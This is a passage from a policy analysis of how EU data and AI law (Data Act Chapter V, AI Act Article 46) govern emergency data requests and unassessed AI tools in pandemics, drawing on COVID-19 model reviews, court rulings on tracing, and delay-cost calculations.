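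Drivers can at least find out about a request, because the authorities must publish it online unless doing so would endanger public security. The requesting body can share the data with a contractor only under a publicly available agreement.

The authority may not use the data for a purpose incompatible with the stated one. It must erase the data as soon as it no longer needs them for the stated purpose, and tell the company that it has done so. Researchers who received a copy may keep it for up to six months longer. The law sets no fixed date for erasure, so in practice the authority itself is the first to judge whether it still needs the data.

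Bodies that investigate or prosecute offences cannot use Chapter V for that work. However, the chapter leaves national criminal procedure untouched, so it does not clearly prevent a prosecutor from ordering a health ministry to hand over data the ministry has already obtained. Singapore's ministers overlooked a general power of this kind.

### The proposal to narrow the power

In the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, the Commission proposed to confine these demands almost entirely to public emergencies. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates the proposal to 19 November 2025. The member states' version, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dates from 22 June 2026.

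| Situation | Data Act now | Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Before an emergency is official | Non-personal data for a specific legal task, after trying other means | No power to demand data |
| During an emergency | Non-personal data first, then personal data if that is not enough | The same |
| Recovery afterwards | Non-personal data, after trying other means | Non-personal data that the authority cannot do the recovery work without |
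| Official statistics unrelated to an emergency | Non-personal data, after trying other means | No power to demand data |

The Commission also wanted to allow requests for "mitigating" an emergency. The Council removed the word because it considered mitigation part of responding. It also specified that an authority can respond only to an emergency that is under way and officially declared.

The new article would have companies provide personal data in pseudonymised form "where possible". This sounds weaker than the current wording, but the difference may be small because the Council text keeps the separate duty on companies to pseudonymise personal data. The Commission told member states in written replies, published in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026), that it was making no material change here and that the authority must still show why non-personal data is insufficient.

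The proposal does not appear to have become law. The June text went to the member states' ambassadors for approval as a mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament. Three days later, two parliamentary committees published a draft report with additional oversight provisions for the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The legislative tracker BILL still listed the measure as a proposal on 7 October 2026, the date of its last recorded activity. EU leaders want an agreement by the end of the year, but the original Chapter V still applies.

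The Commission argues, in a text republished in Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, that governments need company data in a flood or a pandemic, and that companies should not bear extra burdens at other times. It told member states that the non-emergency route was uncertain and that deleting it would make the rules clearer. This is plausible, since a company cannot easily tell whether a statistics office has tried every other means of getting the data.

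Data Stewards objected in *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* that the change would make business-to-government data sharing a last resort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained in *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* that serious changes to data governance had received far less scrutiny than changes to privacy and AI law.

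Deleting the non-emergency route would matter less in a fast outbreak. In the DRC, ten days passed between the alert to WHO and the declaration of the Ebola outbreak. An EU health agency in the same position could use the non-emergency route today, but the company would have 30 working days to refuse, and by then the agency would probably have its declaration. Deleting the route would also do little for privacy, because the route never covered personal data.

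The change matters more for preparation. A health agency might want data on a year of past journeys to build a forecasting model before an emergency. The current Act might allow a single request for this data, if a law gives the agency that task and the need is exceptional. It does not allow a regular supply, because its preamble excludes planned or periodic needs. The Council's text would rule out even the single request. Governments would need voluntary agreements or another law to collect journey tables outside emergencies.

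### Permission to use an unassessed AI system

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells it or puts it into use. The assessment checks whether the system meets requirements such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients or set priorities for dispatching ambulances.

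Article 46 makes an exception. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 130* gives the reason, which is that getting new technology quickly may be crucial for people's health and safety. The Act calls the exception a derogation, but it has nothing to do with derogating from a human rights treaty. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, it works as follows:

1. Someone submits a justified request to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the rules on AI products.
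2. The regulator decides whether there are exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health, and whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements.
3. If so, it may permit that specific system in its own country, for a limited period while the assessment continues.
4. It informs the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the permission counts as justified. If someone does, the Commission consults those involved and decides, and the regulator must withdraw a permission that the Commission finds unjustified.

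In urgent cases, law enforcement and civil protection authorities can also start using a system without prior permission, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. They must ask for permission without undue delay, during or after the use. A health ministry or hospital cannot do this unless national law makes it a civil protection authority.

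If the regulator refuses, the authority must immediately stop using the system and discard all its results and outputs. This strict rule suits a list of suspects better than a list of patients, because deleting a patient's score does not undo a hospital's decision to treat someone else first. Deletion could also destroy the evidence a patient needs to show that the software wrongly gave them a low priority. The prompt deletion of the Itaewon phone data caused a similar problem in South Korea. Hospitals might also have to keep some of the information in patients' medical records, and Article 46 does not specify how to reconcile that duty with the duty to delete.

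The exception covers only the assessment procedure. The technical requirements still apply, as do the duties of those who use the system, including a public body's duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The regulator therefore has to conclude that a system meets the technical requirements before the procedure for assessing this is complete. Presumably it would judge quickly from the developer's documents.

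For many systems this is stricter than the ordinary procedure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. Under Article 43, providers of most listed high-risk systems, apart from biometric ones, assess their own products without an outside body. A company that needs to deploy quickly might find it easier to finish its own assessment than to convince a regulator.

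The exception is also narrower in medicine than its wording suggests. If AI is part of a product that already has its own EU safety law, only the exceptions in that law apply. This rule covers medical devices, including software that predicts the course of a patient's illness to guide treatment. For most clinical models, a hospital would therefore have to rely on Article 59 of the Medical Device Regulation. This article lets a national authority permit an unassessed device in the interest of public health or patients' safety, but it does not let the hospital use the device before requesting permission.

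### When the high-risk rules start

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

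The amendment did not change Article 46, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, but the conformity assessment requirement to which it allows exceptions does not apply yet. In December 2026, a ministry therefore does not need permission under the AI Act to use an unassessed triage model. Medical device law and the GDPR still apply.

Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. If a ministry introduced call-sorting software during an emergency in early 2027, it could run the software for more than three years without meeting the new requirements. It might lose the exemption sooner if it kept retraining the software for new variants and this counted as a significant change.

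### What hurried COVID-19 models were worth

Article 46 relies on a regulator being able to judge within days whether a new system is good enough. Experience during COVID-19 suggests this would be difficult.

In April 2020, the epidemiologist Laure Wynants and colleagues published the first version of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review they kept updating. They examined 31 models for tasks such as detecting the disease or predicting who would become seriously ill. They judged all of them at high risk of bias, so the models would probably perform worse in practice than their developers reported.

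They found that some developers had left out patients whose outcome was still unknown, a mistake that is especially easy to make in the first weeks of an outbreak. Suppose a hospital has admitted 100 patients, of whom 10 have died, 30 have gone home and 60 are still in hospital. Without those 60, the death rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. If 6 of the 60 later die, the true rate is 16 per cent, and a model built on the 40 will overestimate the risk of death.

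In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Michael Roberts and colleagues examined software that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020 and reviewed 62 in detail, none of which described a model with potential for clinical use. Some developers had compared adults with COVID-19 to small children with other kinds of pneumonia, so their software may only have learned to recognise children. Others had combined public collections of scans that overlapped, so they may have tested their software on images used to train it.

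A regulator applying Article 46 could have rejected many of these models. The requirements on data quality and accuracy would have been in force, and the reviewers found most of the flaws by reading descriptions of the developers' methods, which requires expertise but doesn't take months. Identifying a good model would have been much harder, because there was little independent data to test one on in spring 2020.

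The results improved as more data became available. In their last update, in 2022, Wynants and colleagues covered 606 models for predicting risk, counting repeat tests of existing models separately. They rated 29 at low risk of bias and 545 at high risk. They found a few that performed adequately, including QCOVID, which estimates people's risk from their GP records.

Even in studies with a low risk of bias, models could be much less accurate with new patients. The usual measure of accuracy is the C index, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who gets worse than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when researchers developed a model, but only from 0.56 to 0.78 when they tested one on other patients.

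Some of the most useful tools were simple. The British 4C Mortality Score uses eight facts about a patient, such as age, breathing rate and oxygen level. Its developers built it from the records of more than 35,000 people admitted to hospital between February and May 2020, and published it that September. Valentijn de Jong and colleagues later tested eight models on patients from 18 countries, and the 4C score did best, with a C index of about 0.80.

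In 2020, Rishi Gupta and colleagues tested 22 published models on 411 patients at a London hospital. None was more useful than a patient's oxygen level for predicting deterioration or their age for predicting death. A hospital that could get the same result from a fingertip oxygen monitor would have had trouble showing that the model was necessary.

AI did eventually prove useful in emergency departments. Andrew Soltan and colleagues built software that used routine blood tests and vital signs to identify patients likely to have COVID-19, and checked it at several hospital groups. When they tried it in an Oxford emergency department in 2021, about a year into the pandemic, it typically gave a result 45 minutes after a patient arrived, hours before the laboratory test did.

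AI systems are now far more capable than those of 2020, so these reviews are a poor guide to how accurate a new model would be. They are more useful for judging what evidence a regulator would have, because even for a very good model, hardly any patients would have outcomes to test it against in the first week of an outbreak of a new disease.

### One outbreak under both laws

Suppose a new respiratory virus reaches a member state, and its government officially declares a public health emergency on Monday 4 September 2028. By then all the high-risk rules will be in force, and we assume the Data Act has not changed. The health ministry wants journey data from a carmaker based in the country to forecast where the virus will spread. It also wants hospitals to use an unassessed model that predicts which emergency patients will deteriorate, so that doctors can treat them first. The civil protection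 authority wants to use separate unassessed software that sorts emergency calls and is not a medical device.

| | Journey data | Model for emergency patients | Software for emergency calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The ministry may send its request, but the carmaker may refuse or ask for changes | Hospitals may not use it to rank patients without permission under medical device law | The civil protection authority may start at once if there is an imminent threat to life, and must then ask for permission |
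| Day 10 | The carmaker can no longer refuse and must deliver, unless there is a dispute | Hospitals may use it if the medical device authority has permitted it | Use may continue while the regulator decides or if it has agreed, but must stop if it has refused |
| Day 90 | The ministry may use the data only for its original purpose, and must erase it if it no longer needs it | Hospitals may use it only within the terms of the permission | Use may continue under a time-limited permission, or normally once the system has passed its assessment |

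On day 1, the ministry should ask for counts of journeys between districts, because its forecasts do not require records of individual drivers' trips, even with names replaced by code numbers. It also has to explain why it cannot get equivalent figures elsewhere, for instance from phone companies that already share them voluntarily. Phone data might well be better, because a carmaker's records leave out everyone who travels by train or in an older car.

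If the carmaker receives the request that Monday, its five working days end on the following Monday, day 8. It may hand over the counts earlier, and the Data Act does not prevent the two sides from agreeing to this without a formal request. If the carmaker refuses on day 8 and the ministry disputes the refusal, the ministry may still not have the counts on day 10.

Suppose the regulator gives permission for the call software on day 5 and informs the Commission and the other member states the same day. They can object until day 20, so on day 10 the civil protection authority is using the software lawfully but could still lose its permission. If the regulator instead refuses on day 10, the authority has to discard everything the software has produced since day 1.

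While they wait for permission, the hospitals could run the patient model in the background, without showing doctors the scores, and record what happens to each patient. They would need a legal basis for using the records, and probably approval for a study. But the scores would not affect anyone's place in the queue, and by day 90 the hospitals would have new evidence of how well the model works.

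Suppose the hospitals have seen 2,000 patients by then, of whom 160 deteriorated. The 200 patients the model ranked highest include 100 of the 160, and the 200 that doctors would have picked by age and oxygen level include 96. A difference of four could easily be due to chance, so the hospitals would have little reason to keep using the model. If the model had found 130, they would have a strong case for keeping it and much better data for the assessment.

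On day 90 the ministry can test its forecasts in the same way, by comparing them with where cases appeared and with a forecast based on ordinary travel times. If the journey counts did not improve the forecasts, the ministry no longer needs them and must erase them, even if the emergency continues. The ministry cannot make a new request to the carmaker for data to help the police find people who broke a travel ban.

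## Do the legal conditions slow an emergency response?

Under the EU's emergency clauses, a hospital may not rank patients with an unassessed model until a regulator agrees, and a carmaker can hold back its journey data for a week, which is a long time in a fast outbreak. On 13 March 2020 Michael Ryan, who then ran WHO's emergencies programme, told reporters that anyone who needs to be right before moving will never win against a virus, and that "speed trumps perfection". He was drawing on his experience of Ebola and was not talking about data protection, but his argument applies to it too.

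Infections grow exponentially, so a delay does far more harm than it seems to at the time. An authority can later repair a flawed tool, delete data it should not have taken and release people it wrongly confined, but it cannot reverse deaths that occurred while legal rules were being drafted. *Assessing Pandemic Measures* (Caruana and Borg, 2025) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that public safety weighs more heavily against liberty in times of danger and less in safer times. It also cites research that digital tracing typically prevents more cases while an epidemic is growing, which is when a review would delay it.

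### What a week costs

If infections double every *d* days, they multiply by 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. With a doubling time of four days, a seven-day delay multiplies them by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, so 1,000 infections become about 3,360. If a measure stops all growth on the day it begins, starting it a week late therefore more than triples the final number of infections.

Hardly any data tool is that powerful. Suppose instead that a tracing tool slows the outbreak, so that infections double every five days instead of every four. Starting from 1,000 infections, the totals after four weeks are:

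| What happens to the tool | Infections by day 28 |
|---|---|
| It starts at once and keeps running | 48,500 |
| It starts after a seven-day review | 61,800 |
| It starts at once, but a court stops it on day 14 | 78,800 |
| It never starts | 128,000 |

The review leads to about 13,300 more infections, an increase of 27 per cent. That is a serious harm, but far less than the tripling in the simple calculation. If the tool has an even chance of working, the expected increase is about 14 per cent, and if it doesn't work at all, the delay causes no extra infections.

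Each day without the tool adds about 3.5 per cent to the total, whether the launch is delayed or a court has suspended the tool. On these assumptions, a seven-day review that prevents a four-week suspension breaks even if an unreviewed tool has about a one-in-six chance of being suspended for that long.

Real outbreaks don't grow exponentially for long, because people become more careful and governments impose other measures. The calculation also assumes that nobody can do anything else during the review. In practice, engineers need weeks to build a tool, and lawyers can examine the design in the meantime.

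A government can correct only some errors later. It can delete a database, but it cannot give back the days lost by people whom Israel's phone tracking wrongly kept at home, or restore the anonymity of a patient whose neighbours have identified them.

### Cases where the rules cost time

In Seattle, legal conditions did slow the response, though the rules concerned research ethics and laboratory standards more than data protection. In early 2020 Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist, was running a flu study that had already collected nasal swabs from people with symptoms across the region. She asked officials for permission to test the swabs for the new coronavirus. According to a New York Times report that March, officials refused because the participants had not consented to this test and the laboratory was not certified for clinical work. Chu's team began testing without approval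 on 25 February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently, evidence that it had been spreading locally. Regulators then told the team to stop.

The officials had reason for caution, since an uncertified laboratory could give people wrong results. But that concern was about telling patients their results, and the officials treated it as a reason not to look for the virus. Testing the swabs without names would have been enough to show that the virus was spreading.

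Data protection law has also held up ordinary research. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to the US National Institutes of Health for a long-running diabetes study, because the US agency could not give the legal guarantees the institute thought it needed. An epidemic would not have made this legal problem any simpler.

In England, councils struggled to get local test results. The Financial Times reported that Leicester had 944 new cases in the second half of June 2020, but the public figures, which covered only tests in hospitals and public health laboratories, showed 80. Councils did not receive postcode-level results until late that month, after they had signed data protection agreements. The government announced a local lockdown for Leicester on 29 June. The health secretary's orders had set aside the duty of confidence in March,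 so the law probably allowed officials to share the results much sooner. Either officials wanted more paperwork than the law required or nobody had treated the matter as urgent.

In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, De Souza (2026) writes for the Association of Directors of Public Health that poor access to real-time data made it very hard to monitor whether local measures were working.

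Technology companies' privacy rules can also delay an emergency response. England's first tracing app detected about three-quarters of nearby Android phones in its trial but only 4 per cent of iPhones, largely because Apple restricts what apps can do with Bluetooth in the background. The government abandoned the design in June 2020 and launched the replacement in September. Apple's restriction protects people from apps that secretly track them, but no legislature had decided that it should apply to a health service in a pandemic.

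### Delays with other causes

Many of the worst delays had causes other than legal conditions. The UK had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, and by March it had halted widespread community testing, according to Hits Radio's account of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings. A contact-tracing app approved that month would have had few positive tests to work from and would have had to rely on people reporting their own symptoms. In its submission to the Inquiry, the health department repeated the government's conclusion that the country should have been better prepared.

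American laboratories were still faxing results to health departments. In Melbourne, tracers using a slow, paper-based system could not keep up with the city's second wave. A British health minister told parliament that the government's testing contract with the consultancy Deloitte did not require the company to report positive cases to councils or to Public Health England. No privacy law prevented the government from including that requirement.

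A white paper published on 19 November 2026, the same day as the Inquiry's report on testing and tracing, supports parts of both arguments. In *Digital pandemic preparedness*, Kendall, Abeler-Dörner, Fraser and 18 co-authors (2026) write that governments deployed digital tools late and that the tools had limited impact. At least 90 countries launched contact tracing apps, with an estimated 600 million users, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers urge significant ‘peacetime’ investment in contact tracing apps*. Many countries launched them only after their first wave, when doctors already had some effective treatments and vaccines were not far off.

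Engineers developed the apps quickly, but work on public trust, privacy, equity, knowledge sharing and connecting the apps to health services took longer. Some of the delay may therefore be due to privacy law, but several of these problems would exist without it. The researchers want governments to start the privacy work earlier rather than skip it.

The co-authors include Jason Bay, who led the team behind Singapore's TraceTogether, and several people who worked on or evaluated England's app. They know from experience what caused delays, but they have an interest in governments funding more of this work. They acknowledge that in some countries few people used the apps and the apps had no measurable effect. In *COVID-19 digital proximity-tracing applications*, Lokshina and Lanting (2026) compare several countries and reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that the apps did little to reduce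 transmission because too few people used them and health services integrated them unevenly. Both groups could be right if most of the benefit came from a few countries, such as England.

Enforcing the legal conditions can interrupt an emergency response. Norway had no tracing app for six months after its regulator moved to ban Smittestopp. Defenders of the conditions often point out that time is lost when an unlawful tool is stopped. This is a good reason for an agency to obey the law, but it doesn't show that the law never slows a response. The interruption was harmless only if the tool was doing little good, which was true in Norway because so few people were infected. It would have been much harder to say this of England's app in December 2020.

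### Whether safeguards make people use a tool

A review could prevent more infections than its delay caused if the safeguards persuaded enough people to use the tool. The evidence for this is mixed, although many lawyers and ethicists predicted it during the pandemic.

For *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, Samuel Altmann and colleagues (2020) surveyed 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the United States. About three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install a tracing app. The main reasons for refusing were worries about privacy and hacking, and distrust of the government. But people who distrust their government may refuse any app it offers, however good its safeguards. Survey answers are also a poor guide to behaviour, since far fewer than three-quarters of people used England's app.

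Choice experiments get closer to cause and effect. Researchers describe imaginary apps, vary the features at random and ask people which they would install:

- Marcel Jonker and colleagues (2020) tested 900 Dutch adults for *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*. They predicted that 59.3 per cent would adopt the worst design and 65.7 per cent the best. Age mattered far more than design.
- Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied six features in a survey of about 2,000 Americans for *Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*. Only one, decentralised data storage, made a statistically significant difference to whether people said they would download the app.
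- Laszlo Horvath, Susan Banducci and Oliver James (2020) found the opposite preference in Britain. In *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, people preferred a centralised system run by the NHS, and reminding them about data breaches did not significantly change their choices.
- Tianshi Li and colleagues (2021) tested 1,963 Americans for *What makes people install a COVID-19 contact-tracing app?* Personal differences, such as concern for others and fear of the virus, mattered more than whether the app was centralised or used location data.

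The Dutch difference of 6.4 percentage points has a larger effect than it first appears, because both people in an encounter need the app. If users were evenly spread, the worst design would cover about 35 per cent of encounters and the best about 43 per cent, nearly a quarter more. However, these are predictions from hypothetical choices, and well under half of the Dutch population ever downloaded the real app.

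In *Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app*, Simon Munzert and colleagues (2021) combined a German survey panel with tracking data from participants' phones to measure actual rather than self-reported use. Videos that explained the app and encouraged people to use it had very little effect, but small payments increased uptake strongly.

Safeguards therefore probably raise uptake by a few percentage points where people distrust whoever runs the system, and perhaps not at all where they trust it. The American and British results suggest that the same feature can attract people in one country and put them off in another. The experiments also mostly varied technical features, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a sunset clause or court supervision. A government that wants more users quickly might do better to pay them. But people can respond to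 a payment without knowing or caring what happens to their data, so high uptake would not show that the tool was proportionate.

### How fast courts and regulators can act

On 17 April 2020 Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, issued Provisional Measure 954, which had the force of law from that day. It ordered phone companies to give the national statistics agency, IBGE, the names, phone numbers and addresses of all their customers. IBGE wanted to interview households by phone because its staff could no longer visit them. The bar association and several political parties challenged the order, and Justice Rosa Weber of the Supreme Court suspended it on 24 April. The full court confirmed the suspension on 7 May by ten votes to one.

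Weber found that the measure did not adequately explain how or why IBGE would use the data, and that it contained no technical or administrative protection against leaks and misuse. It required an impact assessment, but this only had to be published after the companies had handed over the data. The measure also covered practically everyone with a phone, although a household survey needs only a sample.

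The suspension did not prevent the survey. On 4 May IBGE began phoning about 193,000 households a month to ask about COVID-19, using numbers it already had from an earlier survey. Response rates in its main labour survey fell sharply that year, and better phone numbers might have helped. But the agency could have asked only for the numbers of the households in its sample, a tiny fraction of the data.

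Slovakia's Constitutional Court took longer. On 25 March 2020 parliament amended the telecoms law to let the public health authority obtain phone users' data, including their locations, from the operators. A group of MPs challenged the amendment, and on 13 May the judges suspended parts of it. They considered it too vague about what officials could do with the data and found too few safeguards against misuse. Slovakia was detecting only a handful of new cases a day by then, so the suspension probably did little to hinder the response. It doesn't show how much a similar ruling would hinder one while cases were doubling every four days.

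The state of Kerala, in India, had hired Sprinklr, an American software company, to analyse data on patients and people at risk. On 24 April, the same day as Weber's order, the High Court of Kerala let this work continue but told the state to anonymise the data before the company saw it and to obtain people's consent for future collection.

| Court | Measure began | First order | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
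| Israel, phone tracking | 17 March 2020 | 19 March 2020 | 2 |
| Brazil, customer data | 17 April 2020 | 24 April 2020 | 7 |
| Kerala, Sprinklr contract | 2 April 2020 | 24 April 2020 | 22 |
| Slovakia, telecoms data | 25 March 2020 | 13 May 2020 | 49 |

All four orders were provisional, and a final judgment can take years, as it did in South Korea. Villarreal found no national court that had declared digital tracing illegal in itself. Judges objected to how governments carried it out, which usually leaves officials free to try again with a better design.

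Regulators can also work quickly before a launch. Apple and Google announced their tracing system on 10 April 2020, and the UK's Information Commissioner published an opinion on it a week later. She reviewed only the proposed design and did not approve the apps that others would build with it. The RECOVERY trial, which tested COVID-19 treatments in British hospitals, needed approval from both an ethics committee and the medicines regulator, yet it enrolled its first patient nine days after the researchers drafted the protocol. RECOVERY started quickly partly because Britain already had a national network for running clinical trials. OpenSAFELY's developers had to build their platform first and took 42 days.

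### Ways to act quickly within the law

Parliament can enact the powers in advance, as South Korea did with Article 76-2, so that officials have a legal basis to act from the first day. But legislators cannot know what the next outbreak will require. A narrow law may omit a tool that officials need, while a broad one will give them a sweeping power for years that nobody has justified for any actual disease. Parliament could reduce this problem by listing the kinds of data in the statute and requiring officials to publish a disease-specific reason before they use each one.

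Short authorisations with sunset clauses let a government begin with weak evidence. This fits the Israeli court's view that urgent authority weakens with time. But renewal can become a habit, as with Israel's 12 consecutive declarations. Even the facts behind a three-week authorisation may be badly out of date well before it expires, because infections that double every four days multiply 38-fold in 21 days. A stopping rule, like the one Norway could have set for Smittestopp, would end the power early if the tool found too few people.

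A rapid impact assessment takes days instead of months. While engineers are still building the tool, a small team can write down what data it needs, who will see the data, what less intrusive options exist and when collection will stop. But officials who have already decided to launch may write an assessment that justifies their decision, as seems to have happened with Smittestopp. Haste makes this worse because outsiders have less time to object. Publishing a draft on the day the engineers start work would give critics a few weeks to respond without delaying the launch.

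The Oxford white paper favours building the tools between outbreaks. The Oxford Martin School quotes Christophe Fraser, who directs the programme behind the paper, calling for apps that can support the response "from the first days of the next pandemic". *Non-traditional data in pandemic preparedness and response* (2025) calls for similar preparation for non-traditional data, such as mobility traces. It recommends a public collection of successful and unsuccessful uses from COVID-19 for governments to learn from. In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also tells governments to set up ways to collect, analyse and securely share data before the next pandemic.

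Governments that approve tools before an emergency may prepare for the wrong disease. A Bluetooth app that measures how long two people were close together would be of little use against cholera, which spreads mainly through contaminated water, and of limited use against Ebola. Kendall and colleagues try to address this by setting out requirements for a range of pathogens and settings. Parliament can decide in advance who runs a tool, what it records and when the data must be deleted, but whether the tool is necessary and proportionate depends on the disease and the alternatives, so someone has to decide that again when the outbreak begins.

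Preparedness can also become an argument for permanent access to data. De Souza wants the NHS and councils to routinely share detailed data, down to postcode level. This would have helped Leicester, but De Souza also wants it for improving people's health in general, a much broader purpose than stopping an epidemic. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body that assesses readiness for health crises, warns in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* that without effective governance, AI and digital tools could reduce health security.

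The fastest option is to launch first and review afterwards, as Article 46 of the EU's AI Act allows civil protection authorities to do in some urgent cases. But a faulty tool can harm people in the first weeks, and by the time of the review, the officials running it will have a reputation to defend. Launching first is therefore much easier to justify for an app that people can delete than for software that orders them to stay at home.

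Judges who review a measure after its launch face a similar choice between speed and rigour. According to Caruana and Borg, the legal scholar Ladislav Vyhnánek and colleagues found that most courts deferred to governments during COVID-19. Strict review would have protected rights better but risked slowing the response. Vyhnánek and colleagues propose "semiprocedural review", in which judges examine whether the government considered the available evidence, weighed the alternatives and explained its decision. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar approach in March 2021 when it faulted ministers for renewing phone tracking without measurable criteria.

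Judges could review the government's reasoning fairly quickly, because they would mainly need its own records. But a government with good lawyers could document its reasoning perfectly and still be using a tool that finds few of the people it is meant to find. Judges would therefore also have to ask for the tool's results, and a government that had not collected any would have trouble justifying the tool's continued use.
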